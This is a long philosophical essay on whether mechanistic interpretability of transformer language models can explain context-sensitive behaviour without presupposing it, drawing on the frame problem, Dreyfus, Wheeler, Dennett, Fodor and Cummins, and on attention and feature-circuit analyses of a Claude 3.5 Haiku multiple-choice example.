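# Can mechanistic decompositions of neural networks explain context-sensitive behaviour without presupposing it?

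## Neural network components and context-sensitive behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs its task well. The field is needed because nobody writes the resulting algorithm or can simply read it off the weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to work of the 1980s and earlier, including studies of how networks spread one concept over many units. Much current research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in a text and output a probability for every possible next piece of text.

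*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual interpretability method into three steps: researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose a role for each part, and then test the proposals. This produces a kind of explanation that philosophers of science know from biology and physics. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), a mechanistic explanation identifies a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. For a neural network, this means a mechanistic decomposition, which describes the network as components with stated operations whose interaction produces the behaviour.

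Context-sensitive behaviour is hard for mechanistic decompositions to explain. A system behaves in a context-sensitive way when it uses, ignores or interprets the same item differently depending on what surrounds it, in a way that suits the task. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, "In what year did World War II end?" with the options "(A) 1776", "(B) 1945" and "(C) 1865". The prompt also included the beginning of the reply, "Answer: (", so the model only had to supply a letter, and it supplied "B".

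If the options stay the same but the question asks for the year the American Civil War ended, the correct letter becomes C, and for the year of the Declaration of Independence it is A. The date "1945" determines the answer to the original question but is a distraction in the other two. The text immediately before the answer, an opening bracket, is identical in all three cases, so the information that determines the letter must come from earlier in the prompt and reach the position where the model produces its answer.

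### How a transformer computes the next token

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed for that token during training, which had 512 entries in the original translation model. It also adds information about each token's position, because the model could not otherwise use word order. Order matters in the multiple-choice prompt because the letter B is tied to "1945" only by coming just before it.

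From here on, every position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers put there. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In the running example, the last position is the opening bracket, so the letter depends on the vector there.

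Layers are either multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers or attention layers. An MLP layer operates on each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector are the layer's neurons, 2,048 of them in the translation model. An MLP layer can transform information in complicated ways, but only information already present at that position. Attention layers carry information from one position to another.

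Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token from the present one alone. At best, it can reproduce how often one token follows another, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given the question about the war, or any other question, it would output whatever usually follows an opening bracket. Adding MLP layers would not help, because they also process one position at a time, so without attention the question cannot affect the letter.

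An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Training gives each head four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position. It then combines them in three steps:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

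The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$, the destination of the information, matches the key at position $j$, its possible source. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The number $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original model. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave almost no signal for training. The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1 and form the head's attention pattern. In the last step, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and $W_O$ maps the sum to a vector that is added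 to the residual stream. The sums stop at position $i$ because a language model is not allowed to use later text.

Because of the softmax, the attention weight on each position depends on the scores of all the positions the head can attend to. Suppose the reading position is the final bracket and the scores for "1776", "1945" and "1865" are 1, 4 and 1, ignoring all other tokens. The weight on "1945" is then about 91 per cent, and each of the others gets about 4.5 per cent. If the score for "1865" also rose to 4, the weight on "1945" would fall to just under half, even though its own score had not changed.

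The weights in the four matrices stay the same from prompt to prompt, but the model computes a new attention pattern from the vectors the current text produces. This in effect changes the connections between positions, which is how a different question can lead to a different letter.

Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two parts that researchers can study separately. The query-key (QK) circuit sets where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit sets what it copies from there. Their simplified models have attention layers but no MLP layers, so if researchers record the attention weights from one run and treat them as constants, the output becomes a linear function of the tokens, which is far easier to analyse. The split also explains some odd mistakes. If a single head in a one-layer model makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more probable, it must also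 promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the attention weight depends on "keep" and the current word, the copied effect depends on "keep" and the next word, and no part of the head depends on all three. One head therefore gives only a coarse sensitivity to context. With a second attention layer, heads can build their queries and keys from information that earlier heads have moved, which allows much more elaborate patterns.

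### Features in place of neurons

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the parts of an explanation, but they are poor ones because some respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An image classifier has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. To say what a polysemantic neuron contributes on a given occasion, one has to look at what else is going on, so a description of the individual neurons leaves out much of the context-sensitivity. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are no better as natural units, because they are polysemantic too.

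The leading account of polysemantic neurons, the superposition hypothesis, holds that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction (a particular combination of neurons). According to the hypothesis, this works because only a few of the properties are present in any one text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks that display the effect, treats it as likely that the phenomenon carries over to real models and is much less confident about its detailed geometry. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, three tokens remain equally likely in the others, and the average loss (the penalty that training minimises) is ¾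 ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two of the four, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition.

What researchers look for instead are features, directions in the network's internal activity that they treat as standing for one property each. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the activity $x$ of the first as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

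$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is for a given $x$ (zero for most features most of the time), and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately while using few features at once. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons and examined one list of 4,096 features closely. They found the features considerably easier to interpret than the neurons.

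A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again using sparse features, so it can replace the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes the layer's activity. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a version that spans all the layers, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with such a transcoder, the most probable next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts.

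Half is impressive for a replacement built from readable pieces, but it leaves a lot unaccounted for. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 degraded it to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They add that the features one finds depend on the text used to find them. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had them. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that there is one true list of parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They also point out that "feature" is ambiguous, since it can mean a direction inside the network or the property in the world that the direction supposedly represents. Researchers can measure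 the direction, but they have to interpret what it represents.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of components together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues present circuits as attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the transcoder failed to capture. The strength of a connection is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight that links it to the later one. To make these contributions add up, they hold the attention patterns constant at the values recorded on that prompt. Even then a graph may have millions of connections, so they prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

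A graph is a hypothesis about causes, which researchers test by intervening on the network. They switch a component off (ablation), replace its activity with activity from another run (patching), or turn it up or down (steering), and compare the effect with the prediction. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph contains two parallel routes, one from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and the other from the name to features for basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn, the score for "basketball" changed a great deal and the other group changed comparatively little, as expected of parallel routes. If one group had acted through the other, suppressing the earlier group should have weakened the later one too.

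Predictions are not always this accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 + 59, but when researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, it output 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such figures. They also kept the attention patterns fixed during these experiments, so the results could not show any effect that a feature has on where the heads attend. An intervention supports the claim that a component makes a certain difference, but it does not establish whether researchers have described the component in the right terms.

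### Where the explanation could assume the ability

Nobody disputes that current language models are context-sensitive, but people disagree about whether a list of parts and connections explains this ability or relies on it at some unexamined point. Philosophers have long discussed this suspicion as the frame problem, where the worry is that every mechanism for selecting what is relevant will need another mechanism to select what is relevant to it. Applying this worry to circuits in language models is an inference from that older debate. Williams and colleagues, who argue for bringing philosophy into mechanistic interpretability, do not include relevance among their three cases, which are decomposition, features and the detection of deception.

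A decomposition could presuppose the ability by leaving the selection of information unexplained. The original attribution graph for the question about the war has a strong connection from the letter B among the options to the output "B". This is correct but not very informative, because the researchers took the attention pattern as given. Ameisen and colleagues write that such graphs account for the information that flows between positions "but not why the model moved that information". The graph therefore doesn't explain why the model drew on option B when A and C were equally available, which is most of what needs explaining.

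Feature labels can also presuppose the behaviour to be explained. Suppose the explanation adds that a head attends to whichever option carries a feature labelled "correct answer". This is an advance only if we can also say how that feature becomes active on "1945" for this question and would become active on "1865" for another. Otherwise the network has already done the hard part of the task before the point where the explanation starts, and the label hides this.

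The roles of components raise a similar difficulty. Kamath and colleagues name heads for what the heads do on the prompt under study, and note that they do not generally expect a head to have only that role across a broader range of text. If a head helps to find the right option on this prompt and does something unrelated elsewhere, a description of its role holds only in certain contexts, and the account must still explain what makes the role change.

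Finally, a decomposition can presuppose context-sensitive behaviour through the researchers' own judgements. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by a bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Three separate features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings and contexts. The researchers merged them into a single node, reasoning that only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt. The grouping is sensible and makes the graph readable, but the judgement about what mattered came from people who already knew how acronyms work. None of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

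## The frame problem and the regress of relevance

The philosophical worry about relevance began as a problem in logic about keeping track of facts. Early AI researchers who wanted a computer to plan its actions wrote facts about the world as logical formulas and had the machine deduce what each action would bring about. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who coined the term "frame problem", used this method to try to prove that a person can get into conversation with someone by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed until they added an assumption nobody would think to state, namely that a person who has a telephone still has it after consulting the telephone book.

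### What an action leaves unchanged

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose object A is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the rules imply only that it is now in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving A changed its colour.

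The obvious repair is to add a rule for everything an action does not change. Logicians call these rules frame axioms, and the example needs two: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting an object doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, there are M × N action-property pairs, and nearly every pair needs its own axiom because most actions affect very few properties. If a robot has 50 possible actions, its world has 1,000 properties and each action changes 5 of them, the designer must write 250 rules for what changes and 49,750 for what doesn't. Dennett notes in *Cognitive Wheels* that a general rule that blue things stay blue can't replace these axioms, because it would be false as soon as the robot could paint.

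Designers would like to replace all these axioms with a default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A default has to give way to exceptions, such as when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. This was difficult because the logics also had to handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several solutions are now good enough for logic-based AI, and the technical problem is more or less solved.

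Indirect effects show why philosophers thought the technical problem was part of a larger one. Dennett imagines a robot that makes a turkey sandwich and carries the plate to a table. If the robot assumes that nothing changes except what the definition of "carry" mentions, it will conclude that the plate is now on the table and the turkey is still in the kitchen. A programmer can patch the definition of "carry" or "plate", but doing so creates other problems.

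### From unchanged facts to relevant facts

Dennett's best-known illustration is a story about robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, the bomb comes out too. R1 has the information that the bomb is on the wagon, but does not infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers' final attempt, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore until the bomb explodes.

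R2D1 had to examine each implication in order to dismiss it, so its labels saved no work, even though nothing in the story suggests that any were wrong. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky making a similar point about logic. Axioms only ever permit further conclusions, so a system with added axioms about relevance still produces every useless theorem, along with a statement that the theorem is irrelevant. In Dennett's view, a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first going through it. Better knowledge would not solve this, because even if R1D1 had the exact probability of every effect, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the moving wagon, it would still have to find that figure among all the others in time.

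The frame problem raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The computational one is how a system can work out the consequences of an action without checking everything the action leaves unchanged. Programmers have a serviceable answer, which is to update only the entries the action directly concerns. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates its record of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains. If there was a spoon in the cup, its record of the spoon's location will now be wrong, but this does no harm until the robot needs a spoon.

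The epistemological question is how the robot could ever tell that it had revised everything it should. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast access to information does not answer this question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia shows with a web search. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but the user has already decided what to look for. Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant would not help either, because relevance depends on what the robot is doing. If it is making tea, it matters that someone can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the surface under the cup is now exposed.

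Fodor argued that nobody can specify in advance what will be relevant. Evidence from any field may turn out to count when scientists assess a theory, and he held that anything a person knows could likewise bear on what they should conclude when forming ordinary beliefs. He regarded this as a fundamental barrier to a computational account of how people form beliefs. Even if very little is relevant on any one occasion, what is relevant changes between occasions, so a designer cannot exclude information just because it is irrelevant to one of them.

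### The regress of contexts

Minsky proposed organising a program's knowledge into descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames. A frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a program can use this frame only if it has recognised that it is at a birthday party. Dreyfus (2007) recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that he expected such programs to need frames for recognising the relevant frames, and further frames for recognising those. He took this regress as a sign that the approach was wrong and that storing more knowledge would not fix it.

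Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes an earlier passage in which Dreyfus illustrates the regress with an example. To pick out two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must treat shape and hair as relevant, and shadows and highlights as irrelevant, which it can do only in a broader context where faces are expected, such as a home. It must then recognise this context as social, so that it attends to the people and not the clouds, which again requires selecting the relevant features.

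The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the wider context must already be fixed before a program can identify the parts. A program could instead let weak evidence for eyes and weak evidence for a face strengthen each other until it settled on both, which would remove the strict order of steps that the regress relies on. But one would still have to explain why these pieces of evidence affect each other and the many other marks in the picture do not.

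Wheeler takes a related point from Horgan and Tienson (1994), who find a difficulty even in a single act of retrieval. If a system retrieves an item from memory and then decides whether it is relevant, the original problem remains, because the system must retrieve irrelevant items to reject them. If it tries to decide before retrieving the item, it has nothing on which to base the decision. Wheeler describes the result as a kind of cognitive paralysis.

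Wheeler, drawing on Dreyfus, argues that the problem returns at every level because the standard approach in cognitive science starts with elements that have no contextual significance of their own. His example is David Marr's theory of vision, which begins with the intensity of light at each point of the retina and ends with the three-dimensional shapes of objects. Both descriptions are the same whatever the viewer is doing. Something else must therefore determine which elements matter now, and if that is also free of context, a further element must determine when it applies. On this view, the regress would stop at any element that, because of how it is built, works only where it is appropriate.

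### Rules of thumb and limited thinkers

People do not consider everything before they act. They have little time and imperfect memories, settle for solutions that are good enough, and regularly overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, as novice chess players do. The economist Herbert Simon called such limited but workable thinking bounded rationality. Defenders of AI have cited these limits to argue that the frame problem sets a standard no thinker meets. This reply succeeds against some statements of the problem. For example, Fodor asked how a robot could be completely confident that it had not failed to consider something important, and people never have that confidence either.

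It is less successful as an account of how people usually manage to consider the right things. Wheeler discusses a proposal that a system should search only a limited area of its knowledge by tending to apply its strongest and most "goal-appropriate" rules. The system then needs a way to tell which rules suit its goal. If it uses rules of thumb for this, it has to select the right rule of thumb, which raises the same problem again. If it instead applies the same limits in every situation, it will consider less, but Wheeler sees no reason to expect that what it ignores will be irrelevant. R1D1 could have stopped after its first hundred deductions and acted in time, but nothing would have guaranteed that any of those deductions concerned the bomb.

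According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor similarly replied that human limitations may justify having a boundary but do not determine where it should be. Evolution or training could provide a reason for its location. If either eliminated boundaries that worked badly in past situations, the remaining ones would tend to match what mattered in those situations, without any rule for choosing among them. They might not suit new kinds of situations.

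Samuels (2010) gives the most systematic defence of the classical computational account of reasoning in *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance*. He argues that the so-called relevance problems give no grounds for rejecting the account. In his view, some are worrying only if we assume something highly implausible about people's abilities, such as that they reliably find everything relevant in what they know. Others depend on similarly implausible views of what classical computationalists must believe. Samuels accepts that certain versions remain, but regards them as hard research issues for any satisfactory account of cognition rather than objections to the classical account.

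If Samuels is right, critics cannot use the frame problem to show that computation is the wrong basis for a theory of mind. But researchers would still have to produce the explanation, and Samuels himself asks why accounts of cognition, especially classical computational ones, have done so poorly on these issues.

### Explaining the ability or restating it

The arguments so far concern what a machine could do, but Wheeler also raises a difficulty about what counts as an explanation. Suppose a theorist claims that evolution and learning have set up intelligent agents to retrieve the representations that are appropriate to the context and to update the ones that need updating. Wheeler objects that this only restates, in the language of representations, what everyone already agreed on, that intelligent agents use what is appropriate to the context. It doesn't explain how they do so. For Wheeler,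 a theory of intelligence that does not explain context-sensitivity is "no theory of intelligence at all".

Dennett shows how easily this can go unnoticed. A child who is spanked each time she reaches for the cookies learns to leave them alone. The traditional explanation is that she has come to connect the idea of reaching for a cookie with the idea of pain. This doesn't explain why the idea of pain makes her hold back rather than, say, recite poetry. The gap is easy to miss because we already know what "pain" means, but explaining it is the main task for anyone who has to build the mechanism. An internal state does not produce the right effects just because a theorist has given it a meaningful name. Dennett was writing about ideas in the mind, not neural networks, but the same caution applies to a feature that researchers label "correct answer".

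Wheeler's objection allows explanations that mention retrieval, but the theorist must describe the retrieval without using the terms "appropriate" or "relevant". A component simply assumed to select what is relevant would be a homunculus, a small agent inside the system with the ability the theory was meant to explain.

### Flexibility within a context and between contexts

Wheeler thinks explanations of the required kind exist for part of the problem. He distinguishes the intra-context frame problem of how a purely mechanistic system acts appropriately and flexibly within one context from the inter-context frame problem of how it adapts to new contexts when the number it might meet is indefinite.

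His example for the intra-context problem is how a female cricket finds a mate, which the roboticist Barbara Webb modelled in a robot. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to a sound, so she can reach a singing male by continuing to move towards that side. Each ear connects to a neuron that affects her movements, and the activity of these neurons decays at a rate that fits the rhythm of her species' song. Sounds with another rhythm therefore do not produce the right movements. Because the mechanism works only for that song, the cricket does not process sounds in general and then decide which one is relevant, and the regress does not start.

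The drawback of a special-purpose mechanism is that it is useful for only one thing. Wheeler finds it mysterious how any collection of purely special-purpose mechanisms could account for open-ended adaptation to new contexts. He looks for an answer in systems whose parts continually alter one another's contributions.

Dreyfus makes a similar complaint about Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots, which rely on their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. They have no model to update, but they respond only to a fixed set of features, so they "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. He says much the same of AI programs from the 1960s and early 1970s that worked in micro-worlds, artificial settings in which the programmer had decided in advance which few features could matter.

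Wheeler's distinction also applies to the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. A mechanism that matches the question to one of three lettered options might be as specialised as the cricket's. A complete description of it could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", but not how the model comes to use that mechanism here and not, say, in a story where a teacher reads the same question aloud and a pupil interrupts.

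### Does the problem outlast sentences?

The philosophical frame problem owes much of its importance to the view that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations. It may still arise for a language model, which does not keep its knowledge as a list of sentences to check and revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one can argue the problem does not depend on such representations, and cites Samuels along with a 1998 article by Haselager and van Rappard on the frame problem and connectionism, the approach that models thinking with neural networks. Dennett had already asked how to design a system that reliably ignores what it should in many different circumstances, whatever the format of its knowledge, and remarked that following explicit rules was not central to the problem.

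Horgan and Tienson are more hopeful about networks. They suggest describing a brain or a neural network as a dynamical system, by how its overall state changes over time, and think this might lead to a solution that classical cognitive science lacks. Wheeler, by contrast, includes mainstream connectionism in the approach he criticises, because he thinks the trouble comes from context-free elements, which need not be sentences.

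A transformer gives each token the same starting vector in every text, so at first sight it seems to fit well with the diagnosis Wheeler made nine years before the first transformer. But the model cannot fall into an endless regress while it runs, because it has a fixed number of layers and produces an output, right or wrong, after the last one. An attention head does compare its query with the key of every position it can read, much as R2D1 examined every implication, but each comparison is a simple calculation and all of them can run in parallel. Horgan and Tienson's difficulty about retrieval is also less severe, because a position's key is separate from its value and works rather like a library catalogue entry, which lets a reader judge a book without fetching it.

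The regress therefore does not show that a transformer must fail, but it reappears when someone tries to explain why one succeeds. An attention head computes its queries and keys with the same matrices for every text, so the explanation must show how they pick out what is relevant in each text. Saying that an earlier component marked the right position only moves this question back. The explanation must eventually reach operations that can be described without mentioning relevance. The number of layers limits how far back the question can move, but researchers may still be unable to answer it at the first layer.

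### Passing a test of relevance

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turned the frame problem into a behavioural test for 12 language models, one of them in two versions. Each model had to act as a city guide and decide which of ten facts affected the route to the library. The facts included an apartment building that might collapse, delays at the railway station and free ice cream at a shopping mall. The prompt then added roadworks, a closed path near a café and a wish to take the train to a museum afterwards. The train trip made the station delays relevant to someone who at first only wanted to reach the library.

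Each model answered five times without seeing any examples. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60 on six criteria, including selection of relevant information and adaptation to changes. ChatGPT o3 came first with an average of 53.6, followed by ChatGPT-4o itself with 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 41.0. The best of the small open models, Phi-3 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, scored about 28, and six others scored 10 or less. Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to give substantial answers to a problem that many had considered theoretically intractable.

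The scores are too unreliable to support fine comparisons. The only marker was one of the language models being tested, although Oka numbered the answers to hide which model had written them. Phi-3 scored 28 in its normal version and 19 in a compressed one, even though Oka describes the content of their answers as identical on the surface. Oka suggests that the marker may have reacted to small differences in wording. That nine-point difference is larger than the gap between the two best models. The task also resembles a micro-world, because the prompt lists nearly everything that could matter. A model needs general knowledge to see that a collapsing building is dangerous, but the prompt already tells it that the building is there.

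A better test could fix all of this and still not explain the ability. Fodor and Dreyfus never doubted that people can tell what matters on the way to a library. The lack of an explanation was striking because people do it so easily. A high score is evidence against the view that no such machine could sort the relevant from the irrelevant, but it does not show how the machine does it. One model might have learned from many similar puzzles that closed roads matter and flowers don't, while another might work out how each fact affects the journey, and both could give the same answer to this prompt.

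Changing the facts would help to tell such models apart. Dennett observes that we judge an agent's intelligence partly by asking what it would have done if things had been different, for instance if the turkey for the sandwich had been poisoned. The answers show which facts make a difference to the agent, but not how. He compares this to watching a stage magician, where even the most attentive spectator is unlikely to discover how the trick works. Going backstage and disrupting the performance "in telling ways" is more promising. Ablation, patching and steering let researchers disrupt the internal workings of a neural network in this way.

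## When an explanation of context-sensitivity is circular

Researchers can find out which components of a network affect its answers by disrupting them. Their explanation of context-sensitive behaviour may still presuppose that behaviour, but it can do so in several ways, and not all of them are faults.

Every mechanistic explanation has to name its target, and in that sense presupposes it. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, point out that a mechanism is always a mechanism of something a worm does, such as backing away when someone touches its head, and not of the worm as such. Likewise, we can identify the working parts of a stopped clock only because we first think of it running. An explanation of the multiple-choice example must therefore begin by describing how the letter the model gives depends on the question. Calling B the correct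 answer is harmless at this stage, because "correct" describes what needs explaining. Williams and colleagues want researchers to put more work into such descriptions, for instance by mapping edge cases and patterns of breakdown.

An explanation is circular if it credits a part of the network with the ability it was meant to explain, without explaining how that part does it. An example is "The model answers B because one of its heads picks out the relevant option". This moves the ability from the model to the head but doesn't show how a machine could pick out what is relevant. Wheeler's charge that some theories of mind merely restate context-sensitivity applies here too.

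An explanation can also take the selection of information as given and explain everything else, as attribution graphs do when they use recorded attention weights. Similarly, an account of a train's journey that takes the setting of the points as given correctly describes how the train reached Leeds, but not how the railway sends some trains to Leeds and others to York. Such an account is incomplete, not circular. It misleads only if someone offers it as the whole explanation, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge what their graphs leave out.

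### The homunculus fallacy

In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the name "homunculus fallacy" to the reckless use of words that apply to whole human beings, such as "sees" or "hears", to describe brains or electrical systems. Psychologists and computer experts often defended the practice as a harmless teaching device. Kenny thought it dangerous because, in its most naive form, it amounts to explaining a person's behaviour by a little man inside the person.

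Kenny's complaint was about language, and taken strictly, it applies to much of the vocabulary of interpretability, starting with "attention". But loose vocabulary alone doesn't make an explanation circular. The verb is misleading when a researcher writes that a head "looks for" a year, but nothing is missing from the explanation if the researcher can state the calculation the phrase stands for.

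The more serious fault is to explain a capacity by appealing to that same capacity. Molière mocked this in the doctor who says that a sleeping potion works by its "dormitive virtue". Figdor recalls a farcical example from Fodor in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, in which a person can tie their shoes because a little man inside them follows a rulebook for tying shoes.

Dennett replied in 1975 that homunculi are harmless under certain conditions. Each must have a different and simpler ability than the one the theorist is explaining. The theorist must then break down each homunculus in the same way, until the remaining parts do jobs that need no intelligence and a machine could replace them. The theorist has then discharged the homunculi. Until then, as Fodor put it, a homunculus is a temporary representative for a set of instructions.

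An invented account of the multiple-choice example shows how this would work. Suppose one component copies the name of the event from the question to the final bracket. A second multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix that turns the direction for "World War II" into the direction for "1945". A third compares this direction with each of the three options and gives the most weight to the closest match, and a fourth copies the letter attached to that option. None of these components picks out "the relevant option", and the last three only multiply, compare and copy. The first is still a homunculus, because the account doesn't explain how it tells the name of the event from the other words in the question. Its job is smaller than the original one, but the theorist still has to reduce it to a calculation.

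Figdor rejects the whole procedure because scientists often ascribe the same capacity to a whole and its parts without harm. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms do. Psychologists do this too. Sutton and Barto intended their 1981 model of learning, in which a system comes to anticipate and predict events, to apply both to whole animals and to groups of neurons. Dennett's defence is that such words ascribe only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of a mental capacity to the parts. Figdor objects that a theorist could use this defence to dismiss any evidence that a part has the real capacity. In Figdor's view, an explanation has to remove the mystery about a capacity, but it can still ascribe that capacity to the parts.

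Figdor is right that repetition is not always a fault, but the example of rotation shows when it becomes one. Mentioning rotating nuclei adds a detail to the explanation of why this planet rotates. It doesn't explain what rotation is or how anything rotates, which seems unobjectionable because physicists already have equations that explain this. There are no such equations for relevance, and the general ability is what people are asking about. Attributing the same ability to a part is therefore acceptable only if the account also explains how the part exercises it, a condition Figdor could accept.

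### Simpler capacities and their organisation

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, offers a way to judge how much such an explanation achieves. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are done in the right order. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, as long as no step requires special skill. In both cases, we explain a capacity by analysing it into other capacities that amount to it when exercised in an organised way.

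According to Cummins, analysing a capacity into others is more interesting the less sophisticated those others are, the more they differ in type from the original, and the more complex their organisation is. These measures go together because organisation has to make up the difference between what the parts can do and what the whole can do. Cummins mentions machines that only store ones and zeros but can solve logic problems with enough organisation. He contrasts this with explaining the throbbing noise of the circulatory system by saying that each part makes its own noise and the heart supplies the throb. This explanation is true, but the parts do much the same as the whole and their organisation explains almost nothing.

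The claim that a head picks out the relevant option is no better than this account of the noise. Cummins admits that there is no sharp boundary between trivial and worthwhile analyses, so explanations of context-sensitivity may also be circular to different degrees. Replacing "picks out the relevant option" with "finds the year that goes with the event" is some progress, but we still have to explain how the head finds the year.

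Cummins also rules out explaining a component by what it achieves. The right answer can't explain why a head attends to "1945", because the answer comes after the attention weight and can't have caused it. Cummins argues that a thing's function explains why it is there only if someone put it there for that purpose, as a craftsman does with the pointer of a sundial. Nobody put the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer history questions. Successes during training may have shaped the head, but this would explain where the mechanism came from and not how it works.

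### Which parts belong to the mechanism

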